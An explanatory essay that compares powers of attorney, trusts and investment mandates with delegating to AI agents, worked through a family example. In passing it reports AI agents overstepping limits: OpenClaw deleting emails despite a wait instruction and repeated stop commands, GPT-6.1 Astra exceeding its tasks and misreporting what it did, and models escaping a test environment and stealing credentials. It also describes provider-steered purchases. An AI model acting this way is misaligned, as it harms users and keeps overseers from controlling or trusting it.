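# Powers of attorney, trusts and discretionary investment mandates as precedents for delegating broadly to AI agents

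## The three kinds of delegation and the duties they share

Three legal arrangements let people hand broad control of their property to someone else without giving instructions for every act. A power of attorney is a written grant of authority to act in another person's place. A trust makes one person, the trustee, the owner of property that must be used for another, the beneficiary. A discretionary investment mandate is a contract under which a manager buys and sells investments for a client without asking before each trade. Anyone who takes on one of these roles is ordinarily a fiduciary, which means the law requires them to use their discretion over another's affairs loyally and with care.

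AI agents now do some of this work too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions for a user, such as payments, bookings or trades. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, distinguish it from a program that only writes text. Such a program can write an itinerary, but a person still has to book the flights, whereas an AI agent can buy them itself. Their subject is online commerce, and one of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They class the purchase as software exceeding its user's wishes, a problem lawyers know well from human agents.

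Suppose Ruth is 74. She has a house worth $400,000, an investment portfolio of $600,000, $20,000 in the bank and a pension of $30,000 a year. She spends $54,000 a year, so the portfolio has to supply the other $24,000, or 4 percent of its value. Her son Daniel is her agent under a power of attorney, and her daughter Claire is a beneficiary of a trust. Trouble can arise even if everyone in the family is honest, because if the children expect to inherit, Ruth's spending reduces what they will receive.

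### Who owns, who revokes and who watches

Under a power of attorney, the principal (Ruth) grants authority to the agent (Daniel). Ruth still owns everything, and she can revoke Daniel's authority while she has the mental capacity to do so. If the power is durable, his authority continues after she loses that capacity. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) makes durability the default. It is a model statute for American states to enact, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), whose members are lawyers appointed by the states. Ruth, the person best placed to supervise Daniel, may therefore become unable to do so while he still has authority. To compensate, the act lets a wide range of people, including spouses, descendants and caregivers, ask a court to review an agent's conduct. Claire could petition as Ruth's daughter, although Ruth could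 have the petition dismissed while she still had capacity.

Durability is fairly recent. At common law an agent acted under the direction of a principal, who could end the agency at any time. An incapacitated principal could neither direct the agent nor end the agency, so the agent's authority lapsed. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, points out that this made the instrument useless for anyone planning for disability, and that the main alternative, court guardianship, was cumbersome, intrusive and expensive. Virginia changed the rule by statute in 1954. Ten years later the uniform law commissioners proposed a national model as a "less expensive alternative" for people with little property. Under this model, a judge had to approve the document, a copy had to be filed with the court clerk, and the power ended if the property outgrew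 a ceiling. The few states that adopted the model set ceilings from $3,000 to $60,000. Later uniform acts dropped all of these restrictions, so Daniel can now run an estate of about $1 million without a judge ever having seen his power of attorney.

A trust works differently because ownership of the property passes to the trustee. Hofri's *The Stripping of the Trust* describes a trust, as traditionally understood, as an obligation on the owner of an asset to hold it as a fiduciary and use it for someone else's benefit. Cooper's *Empty Promises* (2008) notes that the settlor, the person who creates the trust, gives up control over the assets when the trust is for others. This is not true of every trust. Morley and Sitkoff's *Trust Law* (2019) treats revocable and irrevocable private trusts as separate branches of American law, and the settlor of a revocable trust can take the property back.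 The settlor's incapacity does not interrupt the trustee's work, since the trustee owns the assets and does not act on the settlor's continuing instructions. Beneficiaries such as Claire are the natural people to monitor the trustee, and they can sue.

With a discretionary mandate, the client usually keeps ownership, often with a separate custodian holding the securities, and can end the contract by giving notice. The client also does most of the supervision by reading the manager's reports. Of the three arrangements, this one is the least suited to a client's incapacity. Because the manager is an agent, the common-law rule may end the manager's authority unless the contract or a statute provides otherwise, and a client who can no longer understand the reports cannot supervise the manager. A durable power of attorney can let someone like Daniel instruct or dismiss the manager on the client's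 behalf.

| | Durable power of attorney | Trust | Discretionary mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the property | The principal | The trustee, for the beneficiaries | Usually the client |
| Who may revoke | The principal, while capable | The settlor, if the trust is revocable | The client, under the contract |
| Who watches | The principal; after incapacity, relatives and others who can go to court | The beneficiaries, and a court if they sue | The client, and the manager's regulator |
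| If the principal, settlor or client loses capacity | The agent's authority continues | The trustee's authority continues | Authority may lapse; someone else must supervise |

A trustee whom the owner cannot control also holds far more power than an agent whom the owner can direct, according to the entry on "fiduciary duties" in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. The entry contrasts people who only hold property for safekeeping, whose tasks a contract can spell out in advance, with trustees and investment managers, whose tasks a contract can describe only in general terms.

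### Why a longer document would not be enough

Listing the bills Daniel may pay, the shares he may sell and the most he may spend would be a poor way to protect Ruth. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains that nobody can foresee every contingency, and that writing instructions even for the foreseeable ones costs too much. An agent chosen for skill also needs room to use it, so restricting Daniel's powers to prevent harm would also limit how much he could help.

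Other remedies are also imperfect. Monitoring requires expertise that the principal often lacks. Results can mislead, because a house may fail to sell due to the broker's idleness, the owner's asking price or a slump, and the owner can seldom tell which. Tying pay to results helps only partly. In an example that Sitkoff borrows from earlier writers, a broker on a 5 percent commission has no reason to put in $100 of extra effort to raise the price by $1,000, since the broker would receive only $50 of the increase. Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses caused by such differences of interest or knowledge, plus the cost of limiting those losses.

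Designers of AI agents face the same difficulty, because the goal a developer or user sets rarely rules out every undesirable way of reaching it. Riedl and Desai compare this with the gaps in a human agent's instructions. Agency law fills those gaps with implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. tomorrow and allows $100. An agent who distrusts the post may reasonably pay a courier $95 instead of using the $75 postal service. If the agent spends $150, however, they have exceeded their authority and owe the extra $50.

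The idea of implied authority carries over to AI agents fairly well, because training can make a model better at inferring what a user left unsaid. These inferences are least reliable when circumstances change. For example, learning to look for the best price gives an agent little guidance when bird flu has made all eggs expensive and the household still needs food. The $50 carries over badly, because a program has no money of its own to lose.

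That threat of having to pay afterwards does much to deter misconduct by human fiduciaries, and Sitkoff regards deterrence as the core of the system. The agent may act at once, and the principal can later ask a court whether the act served the principal's interests. The court's tests have to be general because they must cover cases nobody foresaw. The duty of loyalty forbids the fiduciary to take the principal's property and regulates conflicts of interest. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to act as a reasonable or prudent person would in like circumstances, and to use any special skills they have. Obedience means staying within the authority granted, and good faith means, at a minimum, honesty. Courts apply loyalty and care by asking what the parties would have agreed if they had anticipated the situation, which in effect completes their contract.

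General standards are expensive to litigate, and it is hard to predict how courts will apply them. Courts and legislatures have therefore added narrower rules for recurring situations, such as duties to keep records and not to mix trust property with the trustee's own. A fiduciary who gets around the narrower rules still has to satisfy the general standards. The combination is better than either alone, though it depends on a court being available as a last resort.

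### From withheld powers to broad ones

Trust law, by contrast, began by giving trustees few powers. *Why Did Trust Law Become Statute Law in the United States?* (Langbein, 2007) traces this approach to a time when wealth was mostly land. English landowners used trusts to choose who would receive their land at death, which medieval law did not let them do by will. Trustees needed few powers because the family commonly lived on the land and managed it, while the trustees held title and eventually passed it on. In the early nineteenth century, trustees still had no inherent power to sell, which protected the beneficiaries from bad sales.

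The method stopped working when the typical trust came to hold shares and bonds, because someone has to buy, sell and rebalance a portfolio. The Uniform Trustees' Powers Act of 1964 let trustees do, without a court's permission, whatever a prudent person would do for the purposes of the trust. The duties that guard against abuse of these powers grew with them, and they include the prudent investor rule, under which courts judge a trustee's investing by the whole portfolio. Langbein, who helped draft several of the later uniform acts, treats the change as a necessary adaptation. Hofri, however, examines seven recent reforms of trust law and would reverse all but one.

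The old strategy of withholding powers suits AI agents better than one might expect from its history, because it requires no lawsuit or threat of punishment. A program without access to Ruth's brokerage account cannot trade in it, whatever has gone wrong inside the program. But it also cannot sell shares on the day Ruth needs the cash, which is the same drawback that beneficiaries of trusts faced.

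### Which duties a principal can change

Most fiduciary duties are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Section 114 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* separates these defaults from the duties that no document can remove. The act draws on a national survey of lawyers by the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trust and Estate Acts, which received 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. Over 70 percent of respondents favored a default standard that the principal could alter.

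An agent who has accepted the appointment has three fixed duties: to follow the principal's reasonable expectations so far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest; to act in good faith; and to stay within the authority granted.

The principal can alter or omit six others:

- acting loyally for the principal's benefit;
- avoiding conflicts of interest that impair the agent's impartiality;
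- using the care, competence and diligence usual among agents in similar circumstances;
- keeping records of receipts, payments and transactions;
- cooperating with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions;
- trying to preserve the principal's estate plan, if the agent knows it and it still serves the principal's best interest.

Loyalty and care are on the alterable list, which may seem odd at first. NCCUSL's comments give a reason for making loyalty alterable. Ruth might want Daniel to put some of her money into his own business to help him, but unless she makes that wish clear, the investment may look like a breach. She can authorize it. Even if she strikes out the loyalty clause, though, she cannot release him from following her known expectations or, where he knows of none, acting in her best interest.

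The duty of care is less protected. The act defines good faith as "honesty in fact", so a careless agent can still act in good faith. Section 115 lets a principal include a clause excusing an agent's breaches in advance, unless the agent commits them dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to the purposes of the power or the principal's best interest. The clause also fails if someone inserted it by abusing a relationship of trust with the principal. If Ruth freely signed such a clause and Daniel then honestly mismanaged the portfolio, Claire might prove every mistake and still recover nothing for her mother.

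Sitkoff gives two reasons for fixing some duties even when the principal is an adult who can read the terms. The first is that a fully informed principal would seldom give up these duties, and principals in ordinary trusts and agencies often are not fully informed. He accepts that this is paternalistic. The second is that outsiders need to know what sort of relationship they are dealing with. Someone who may do as they please with property has received a gift, whatever the document calls it. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed trustees' decisions even though the trust document declared them "not subject to review by any court".

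It is unclear how firm that core remains. Greenleaf Trust's *Whats Happened to Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that a conference speaker observed that Tennessee law apparently lets a trustee act in bad faith, and asked whether a trust then exists at all. Her remark is secondhand and not a reading of the statute, but it fits the wider complaint that states have let settlors remove too much of a trustee's duty. Sitkoff's argument about uninformed principals applies at least as strongly to AI agents. Few users will study the terms set by a provider (the company that develops an AI agent or offers it to them), so a duty that those terms can remove will protect few users.

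### Sole interest and best interest

Lawyers disagree about how strict the duty of loyalty should be. Under the "sole interest" rule, a trustee must act only in the beneficiary's interest. If the trustee has a personal stake in a transaction, the beneficiary can undo it without showing any loss, and the court will not hear evidence that the price was fair or that the trust gained. Under a "best interest" rule, the transaction can stand if it served the beneficiary best, even if the trustee also profited.

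Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, argues that trust law should adopt the best-interest version. The stricter rule took hold about two centuries ago, when the courts that enforced trusts were poor at establishing facts and trustees could easily hide wrongdoing. Better procedure, records and disclosure have weakened that justification. Conflicts are also common and often harmless. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 crown will profit from supplying it, yet the law does not make the patient use a second dentist for the work. Langbein would still presume that a conflicted transaction was improper, but would let the trustee rebut this by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. He acknowledges that Melanie Leslie, another trust scholar, thinks trustees are harder to monitor than he does. He also accepts an outright ban where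 a conflict creates perverse incentives that are hard to detect, as when athletes bet on their own team's performance.

AI agents may belong with the athletes. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The software finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Here the conflicting interest is the provider's, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai argue that developers must add loyalty to their usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to address this problem. Langbein's argument for letting courts consider the merits of a conflicted transaction depends on good records and disclosure. Where the user gets neither, a ban on secret payments from sellers is the safer rule.

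Within families, by contrast, the conflict is plain to everyone, and a ban would exclude most of the people a principal would want to appoint. Under Section 114(d), an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is therefore not liable "solely because the agent also benefits". NCCUSL's comment explains that most agents under powers of attorney are relatives, who often own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit. If Daniel spends $15,000 of Ruth's money on a ground-floor bathroom in the house he hopes to inherit, a strict sole-interest rule would put the spending in doubt because he stands to gain. Under the best-interest test, the answer depends on whether Ruth needed the bathroom and whether the price was sensible.

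JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* cites section 114(d) as an example of watering down the fiduciary principle. The criticism has some merit, because Langbein's proposal for trustees puts the burden of proof on the person with the conflict of interest, whereas section 114(d) does not specify who must prove that the act served the principal. Ruth knew most about what she wanted, but she may be unable to testify if the dispute reaches court after she has lost capacity.

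## Writing the grant of authority

Ruth can authorize Daniel to act for her without describing every transaction. Sections 204 to 216 of NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* define an agent's powers over thirteen subjects, including real property, bank accounts, retirement plans, lawsuits and taxes. Under section 202, a document that names one of these subjects, or cites its section number, incorporates the whole definition. If Ruth writes "stocks and bonds", Daniel can buy and sell her securities, open and close brokerage accounts, pledge the securities for a loan to her and vote her shares. She can change a definition, for example by forbidding loans.

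For each subject that Ruth grants, Section 203 authorizes Daniel to sign contracts, settle claims, read and answer her mail, and hire an accountant or a discretionary investment manager. The list ends with a catch-all, "any lawful act with respect to the subject".

Ruth can initial the subjects one by one on the act's optional form, or a single line that covers them all. A lawyer drafting without the form can instead write that Daniel may do all acts that Ruth could do. Under section 201(c), those words give him authority over all thirteen subjects, but he still cannot do everything that Ruth could.

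### Acts that a general grant leaves out

Some acts need express authorization, which means that the document must state the permission and nobody may infer it from a general grant. Section 201(a) requires it before an agent can:

- create, amend, revoke or terminate a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, under which a co-owner takes the property when the principal dies;
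- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as the one on a pension or a life insurance policy;
- delegate the agent's authority to someone else;
- waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including a survivor benefit under a retirement plan;
- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary and has authority to delegate;
- disclaim property, which means refusing an inheritance or a similar interest (states may leave this one out).

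NCCUSL chose this rule because these acts put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. More than 70 percent of the lawyers in its national survey wanted the same rule for gifts. The optional form lists these acts separately, with a caution that they could "significantly reduce your property" or change who receives it at death, and the principal has to initial each one. The statute also doesn't require banks and buyers to investigate an agent who presents a power of attorney, so the wording of the grant has to provide more of the protection.

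States have adjusted the list. Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) adds exercising a power of appointment, a right to choose who receives certain property. *Authority that requires specific grant* in the Colorado Revised Statutes also covers appointing or removing a trustee, directing a trustee's investments, and acting for the principal as a partner or manager in a business the principal does not wholly own.

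### Why Daniel can sell the house but not give away $10,000

Suppose Ruth's document contains only a general grant. Daniel may sell her $400,000 house, because authority over real property includes selling it. He may not give Claire $10,000 or change the beneficiary of Ruth's pension.

The rule is stricter about the gift than the much larger house sale because of what each leaves Ruth with. If Daniel sells the house at a fair price, she has about $400,000 in cash in its place. After the gift, she has $10,000 less and nothing in return. A new pension beneficiary costs her nothing while she lives, but it redirects money after her death, when she can no longer object. Selling the house may also be the only way to pay for her care. If a general power excluded house sales, many families who needed to sell would have to go to court for the guardianship they had hoped to avoid.

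This reasoning assumes a fair price and an owner who is indifferent between a house and its value in money. Daniel might sell to a friend for $300,000, which gives the friend $100,000 of Ruth's wealth. A court could treat that part of the sale as a gift he had no authority to make, but someone would first have to notice the low price. If Ruth's will leaves the house to Claire and everything else to Daniel, the sale could move $400,000 from Claire to Daniel unless state law gives Claire the proceeds. Or Ruth might want to keep living there. In all these cases she depends on Daniel's fiduciary duties, because the grant allows the sale. She can protect herself better with one line of special instructions, such as a ban on selling the house without Claire's written consent.

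Retirement accounts have a similar gap. Suppose $200,000 of Ruth's portfolio is in a retirement account that names Claire as beneficiary, and Ruth's will divides everything else equally between Claire and Daniel. Daniel cannot change the beneficiary, but section 215 lets him withdraw benefits from a retirement plan. If he moves the whole account into Ruth's bank account, Claire will receive $100,000 less when Ruth dies and Daniel $100,000 more, before tax. He will have changed who inherits the money using only a general power. His duty to preserve Ruth's estate plan may forbid this, unless her power of attorney removes that duty.

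### Limits on gifts

If Ruth initials the line for gifts, section 217 by default limits Daniel's gifts to each recipient to the annual federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. The limit doubles if the principal has a spouse who agrees to split the gift. Ruth can raise or lower the cap in her document.

The $10,000 for Claire would now fit under the cap, but Daniel would still have to follow Ruth's known objectives or, if he didn't know them, her best interest. For gifts, that includes her future needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and history of giving. This test matters more than the cap, because the cap applies to each recipient and does not limit the total. If Daniel and Claire each had a spouse and two children, the cap would allow Daniel to give $19,000 to each of eight people, or $152,000 in one year, which is more than six times what Ruth draws from her portfolio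 to live on.

These limits do not apply to family support. Section 213 lets an agent pay for the housing, food, education and health care of the principal's children, to maintain their customary standard of living. So although Daniel cannot make Claire a $10,000 gift under a general grant, he may be able to pay $10,000 of her tuition. If Ruth does not want that, she has to restrict the family maintenance power as well.

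Unless the document says otherwise, Section 201(b) bars an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant from using any of the expressly authorized powers to give an interest in the principal's property to themselves or to anyone they have a legal duty to support. A neighbor with authority to make gifts could give Ruth's money to Claire but not to himself or his young son. The rule also applies to a sister, a nephew or an unmarried partner. Daniel is Ruth's descendant, so the rule does not protect her from him. NCCUSL explains the exemption for ancestors, spouses and descendants with the example of a spouse who continues the couple's usual yearly gifts to the family.

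In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is more permissive about small gifts and stricter about large ones. Under section 12, an agent with a lasting power over property needs no special clause to give presents on birthdays, weddings and other customary occasions to the principal's relatives and friends, including the agent if he or she is one. The agent may also give to charities that the principal supported or might have supported. Each gift's value must be "not unreasonable" in the circumstances, particularly given the size of the estate. The principal can narrow this power but cannot widen it, and anything larger needs the approval of the Court of Protection. Ruth therefore could not give her agent the power to make large gifts by misreading an English form, as she could with an American one, although the American limit on gifts is a figure that anyone can check.

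### Immediate and springing powers

Ruth also has to decide when Daniel's authority begins. Under section 109 it begins when she signs, unless she chooses a "springing" power, which takes effect on a later date or event, usually her incapacity. In a 2002 survey that NCCUSL cites, 61 percent of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23 percent said springing ones, and 16 percent saw no trend. These figures are lawyers' impressions, not a count of documents. In the same survey, 89 percent of the lawyers thought the law should allow springing powers.

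NCCUSL made powers of attorney take effect immediately by default because it reasoned that anyone Ruth would trust with a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. The argument is sound because a springing power takes effect just when Ruth can no longer watch Daniel. NCCUSL guesses that people who still choose springing powers want to keep their affairs private and hope never to need an agent.

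The drawback of a springing power is that someone has to prove the triggering event. Ruth can name a person to certify her incapacity in writing, and the act gives that person access to her medical information. If she names nobody, a physician or licensed psychologist has to certify it. Suppose she has a stroke on Monday and a $5,000 tax bill is due on Friday. Daniel can pay it at once under an immediate power, but under a springing power he needs the certificate first. Ruth could speed this up by letting Daniel certify her incapacity himself, but he would then decide when his own authority starts, and nobody could challenge his finding by having a physician or psychologist make the determination instead.

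### Permission scopes and signed credentials

The closest software equivalent to the act's list of subjects is the permission scope, a setting that limits which data or functions a program may use. Many services handle scopes through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth access resembles a durable power in that it can continue while the user is offline.

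In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending this system to AI agents. The user first proves their identity to a sign-in provider and registers the agent there, then issues a signed "delegation token" that states what the agent may do. A shop or bank that receives the token can confirm with the sign-in provider that it is dealing with an AI agent, and can check whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. For a flight purchase, the booking site stores the user's card and enforces the spending limit, so the user no longer has to paste a card number into a prompt and ask the agent to respect a budget.

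South and colleagues propose basing these limits on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, and treating written instructions about the task as secondary guidance. A user might write that the AI agent can use the folders for one project but none with financial records. A language model then turns that sentence into formal access rules, which the user checks and approves. If someone tricks the AI agent, it still cannot open the financial folders. South and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into formal rules may be wrong. A user who could not have written the rules may not spot the mistake when checking them.

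Powers of attorney benefit from shared definitions. Where a state has enacted the act, "stocks and bonds" on the form has a meaning that a lawyer can look up. A scope called "manage payments" means whatever the company offering it has decided, and South and colleagues list standard definitions for common tasks as work still to be done. Some connections may have no scopes at all. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, still treats authorization as optional.

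The idea behind section 201(a) could carry over to AI agents more easily than the legal definitions. A user who clicks "allow everything" should still have to approve a short list of dangerous acts one by one, such as changing a beneficiary, permanently deleting records or passing access to another AI agent. This approach has the same weakness as the paper form, where a principal in a hurry can initial every line.

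Software can separate some of these acts easily. Changing a pension beneficiary usually requires its own form or function, and a provider can leave that function out. A gift is harder to isolate, because a $10,000 transfer to Claire looks the same to a bank whether it is a present, a loan repayment or wages for looking after Ruth. A limit of $500 per payment would not stop twenty payments of $500. A yearly limit for each recipient would stop them, but it would also block the loan repayment. Section 201(b) suggests a more workable rule, based on who receives the property. A payment system could refuse transfers to the AI agent's provider and its affiliates unless the user had expressly allowed them, although it would miss a commission that the seller pays to the provider later.

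Payment mandates are signed records of what a user has agreed to buy. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, one kind of mandate records the user's approval of a particular basket at a particular price, which leaves the AI agent little discretion. Another kind records the conditions under which the AI agent may buy while the user is away. This kind has the same gaps as any general grant of authority, and an article on Mondaq gives an example. A user tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. It is out of stock, so the AI agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can prove that the purchase stayed below the spending limit and followed the substitution rule, but not that the user meant to allow a new seller and a delivery premium, which is what the user disputes.

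### Limits that exist only as instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but nothing in its access to her email enforced that limit. OpenClaw then trashed and archived hundreds of messages. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she repeatedly told it to stop, without effect, and finally ran to her computer to shut the program down.

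Yue attributes the failure to the size of her inbox. An AI agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, and when the memory fills up, the software compresses the earlier text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes how this compression loses detail, and Yue believes it removed her instruction, which had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her account is plausible but unconfirmed. She had earlier deleted the standing instructions that told OpenClaw to be proactive, but she told other users that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. OpenClaw replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this is weak evidence against her explanation because she had just restated the rule in her question.

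Whatever the cause, OpenClaw could delete mail, and its only restraint was an instruction in a conversation to wait. With permission to read mail but not delete it, OpenClaw could still have made every recommendation Yue wanted. If Daniel forgets a restriction in Ruth's power of attorney, the restriction is still in the document, where a bank can read it. OpenClaw afterwards wrote Yue's rule into a file that survives compression. The rule is now harder to lose, but it still works only if the program obeys it.

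An agent that remembers its instructions may still exceed its authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. Neither report gives a failure rate, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

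The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. Principals face the same trade-off with human agents, and the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* handles it by giving the agent wide freedom inside each subject and almost none outside. A model has to learn where that boundary lies, and OpenAI judged that this one had not learned it well enough. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the new model's gains on professional work but gives no measure of how well it stays within scope.

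A scope enforced by a bank or an email service works even if the model hasn't learned the boundary, but only if the AI agent uses its own credential. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A more ordinary way around a scope is for users to let the agent log in as themselves. South and colleagues criticize OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that works through a web browser, for relying on the user's own login, which makes it harder to restrict permissions, revoke access or check afterwards who did what. If Ruth lends an AI agent her banking password, the bank cannot limit the agent more tightly than it limits Ruth.

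## Recording the client's circumstances and writing an investment policy statement

Daniel can use his power of attorney to hire a discretionary manager for Ruth's $600,000 portfolio. The manager could have authority to trade without knowing what Ruth needs, so the law requires the manager to find out before trading.

In the EU, this duty comes from Article 25 of MiFID II, the directive on investment services. According to the European Commission's summary, a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, and objectives, including tolerance for risk, and then judge whether an investment fits the client. This process is called a "suitability assessment".

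Article 54 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires each trade that a manager makes for Ruth to meet her objectives and match her tolerance for risk. She must also be able to afford the possible losses and know enough to understand the risks. The UK carried the article into its own law when it left the EU.

### What the manager has to ask

The financial questions cover income, assets and regular commitments, so Ruth would report her pension, savings, portfolio, house and yearly spending. The manager also asks what the money is for, how long she wants to invest it and how she feels about risk. To judge her knowledge, the manager asks which investments she is familiar with, how often she has traded, and what her education and profession are.

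Ability to bear a loss is different from tolerance for it. Suppose the portfolio fell by $135,000, to $465,000. Ruth would be able to bear the loss, because she could still draw $24,000 a year for about 19 years even if her investments only kept pace with inflation and costs, and she could sell the house after that. But if the loss would frighten her into selling all her shares at the bottom of the market, her tolerance is lower than her ability. Article 54 requires a trade to satisfy both tests, so the lower of the two sets the limit.

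When Daniel deals with the manager for Ruth, the manager must assess Ruth's finances and objectives, and Daniel's knowledge and experience. In principle, this keeps Daniel's own appetite for risk out of the assessment, but he may be the one answering the questions about his mother. As her heir, he may want growth and can say that she wants it. The firm must look for obvious inaccuracies, but Article 55 lets it rely on the answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are manifestly wrong, incomplete or out of date. Ruth can protect herself by answering the questions while she still has capacity and giving Claire a copy.

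American law reaches a similar result through the adviser's fiduciary duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, explains this duty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). An adviser must adopt the client's goals and therefore needs a reasonable understanding of them. For a retail client such as Ruth, the adviser has to ask about her financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. An institution that hires a manager only for its bonds can expect fewer questions, because the manager needs to know only what the institution wants from those bonds. A contract can narrow the service in this way, but it cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether.

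### Keeping the facts current

Suppose Ruth moves into a care home and her spending rises to $90,000 a year. Her pension still pays $30,000, so she now needs $60,000 from the portfolio, or 10 percent of its value. Investments chosen for a 4 percent withdrawal may no longer suit her.

The European rules require a firm with a continuing client relationship to keep its information about the client up to date. A firm that provides periodic suitability assessments must do so at least once a year, and more often for riskier clients or investments. The SEC sets no interval but expects an adviser to update a retail client's profile as circumstances require. It lists retirement, a change in marital status and a new tax law as events that could prompt new questions.

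A yearly review in January would not pick up Ruth's February move until the following year. A review triggered by events would pick it up sooner, but only if somebody told the manager. Ruth can ask for both kinds of review and name Claire as a second person to report changes. An AI agent with access to her bank account might notice the higher spending within a month, but it would have to ask whether she was paying for a care home or a new roof.

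### Ruth's investment policy statement

The manager must then turn these facts into instructions in an investment policy statement, which records the client's objectives, risk limits, permitted assets and benchmarks. Article 58 of the EU regulation makes part of this compulsory by requiring the written agreement to list the types of investment and transaction that the manager may use, and any that the client prohibits. Ruth's full statement might look like this.

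| Part | Ruth's terms |
|---|---|
| Spending | Pay Ruth $24,000 a year, rising with inflation |
| Return objective | Preserve the portfolio's value after inflation, as far as the risk limit allows |
| Risk limit | Hold a mix that would lose no more than 10 percent, before withdrawals, in a year when shares fall 30 percent and bonds and cash hold their value |
| Horizon | 20 years, to age 94 |
| Liquidity | Normally hold $48,000 in cash, enough for two years of withdrawals |
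| Permitted assets | Diversified share funds, high-quality bond funds and cash |
| Prohibited | Borrowing to invest, shares in single companies, speculative derivatives |
| Allocation and bands | Shares 30 percent (25 to 33); bonds 62 percent (57 to 71); cash 8 percent (4 to 10) |
| Benchmark | Share, bond and cash indexes combined in the proportions 30, 62 and 8 |
| Review | Every January, and within 30 days of a move, a house sale or a loss of capacity |
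| If aims conflict | Spending comes first, then the risk limit, then preserving real value |

Several of these terms depend on each other. The cash reserve lets Ruth pay her bills after a crash without selling shares at low prices. The bands give the manager some room for judgment but require action when price changes push the portfolio outside them. If rising prices lift shares to 35 percent of the portfolio, the manager has to sell some, even though no purchase broke the rules. Software can block a purchase that would take shares over the ceiling, but it can't stop rising prices from doing so.

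The ban covers only speculative derivatives because the same kind of contract can reduce risk or add to it. The SEC gives the example of a cautious client, for whom a derivative may be suitable to protect against changes in interest rates but not to bet on the market's direction.

### Deciding which aim yields

Ruth's $600,000 portfolio has to return about 7 percent a year before tax to keep its real value. In the first year, she withdraws $24,000, the manager and the funds cost $3,000 (0.5 percent), and the portfolio has to grow by $15,000 to keep up with inflation of 2.5 percent, for a total of $42,000.

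Suppose the manager expects shares to return 8 percent a year and bonds and cash 4 percent. To reach 7 percent, Ruth would need 75 percent of her money in shares. A 30 percent fall in share prices would then cost her $135,000, or 22.5 percent of the portfolio, more than twice her 10 percent limit. With 30 percent in shares, the same fall would cost her $54,000, but the expected return would be only 5.2 percent.

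Ruth could also keep both the loss limit and the portfolio's real value by spending less. A return of 5.2 percent leaves 2.2 percent to withdraw after inflation and costs, or $13,200 a year, so she would have to cut her total spending from $54,000 to $43,200.

So Ruth can have any two of her three aims, and the last row of the table records which one she gives up. Letting the real value fall is a reasonable choice at 74. If the portfolio returned a steady 5.2 percent, she would have about $325,000 left at 94 in today's money, though this is only a rough guide because real returns vary. Daniel and Claire would bear most of the cost of her choice by inheriting less. Daniel would therefore have a personal stake in choosing the riskier portfolio, which is a good reason for Ruth to make the choice herself.

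A user who tells an AI agent to protect her savings and make them grow gives it the same conflict. Unless the agent asks which goal matters more, she may not find out how it resolved the conflict until she has lost money. Writing down the order of priority takes one sentence and works as well for an AI agent as for a human manager.

### What Unilever's pension fund thought it had agreed

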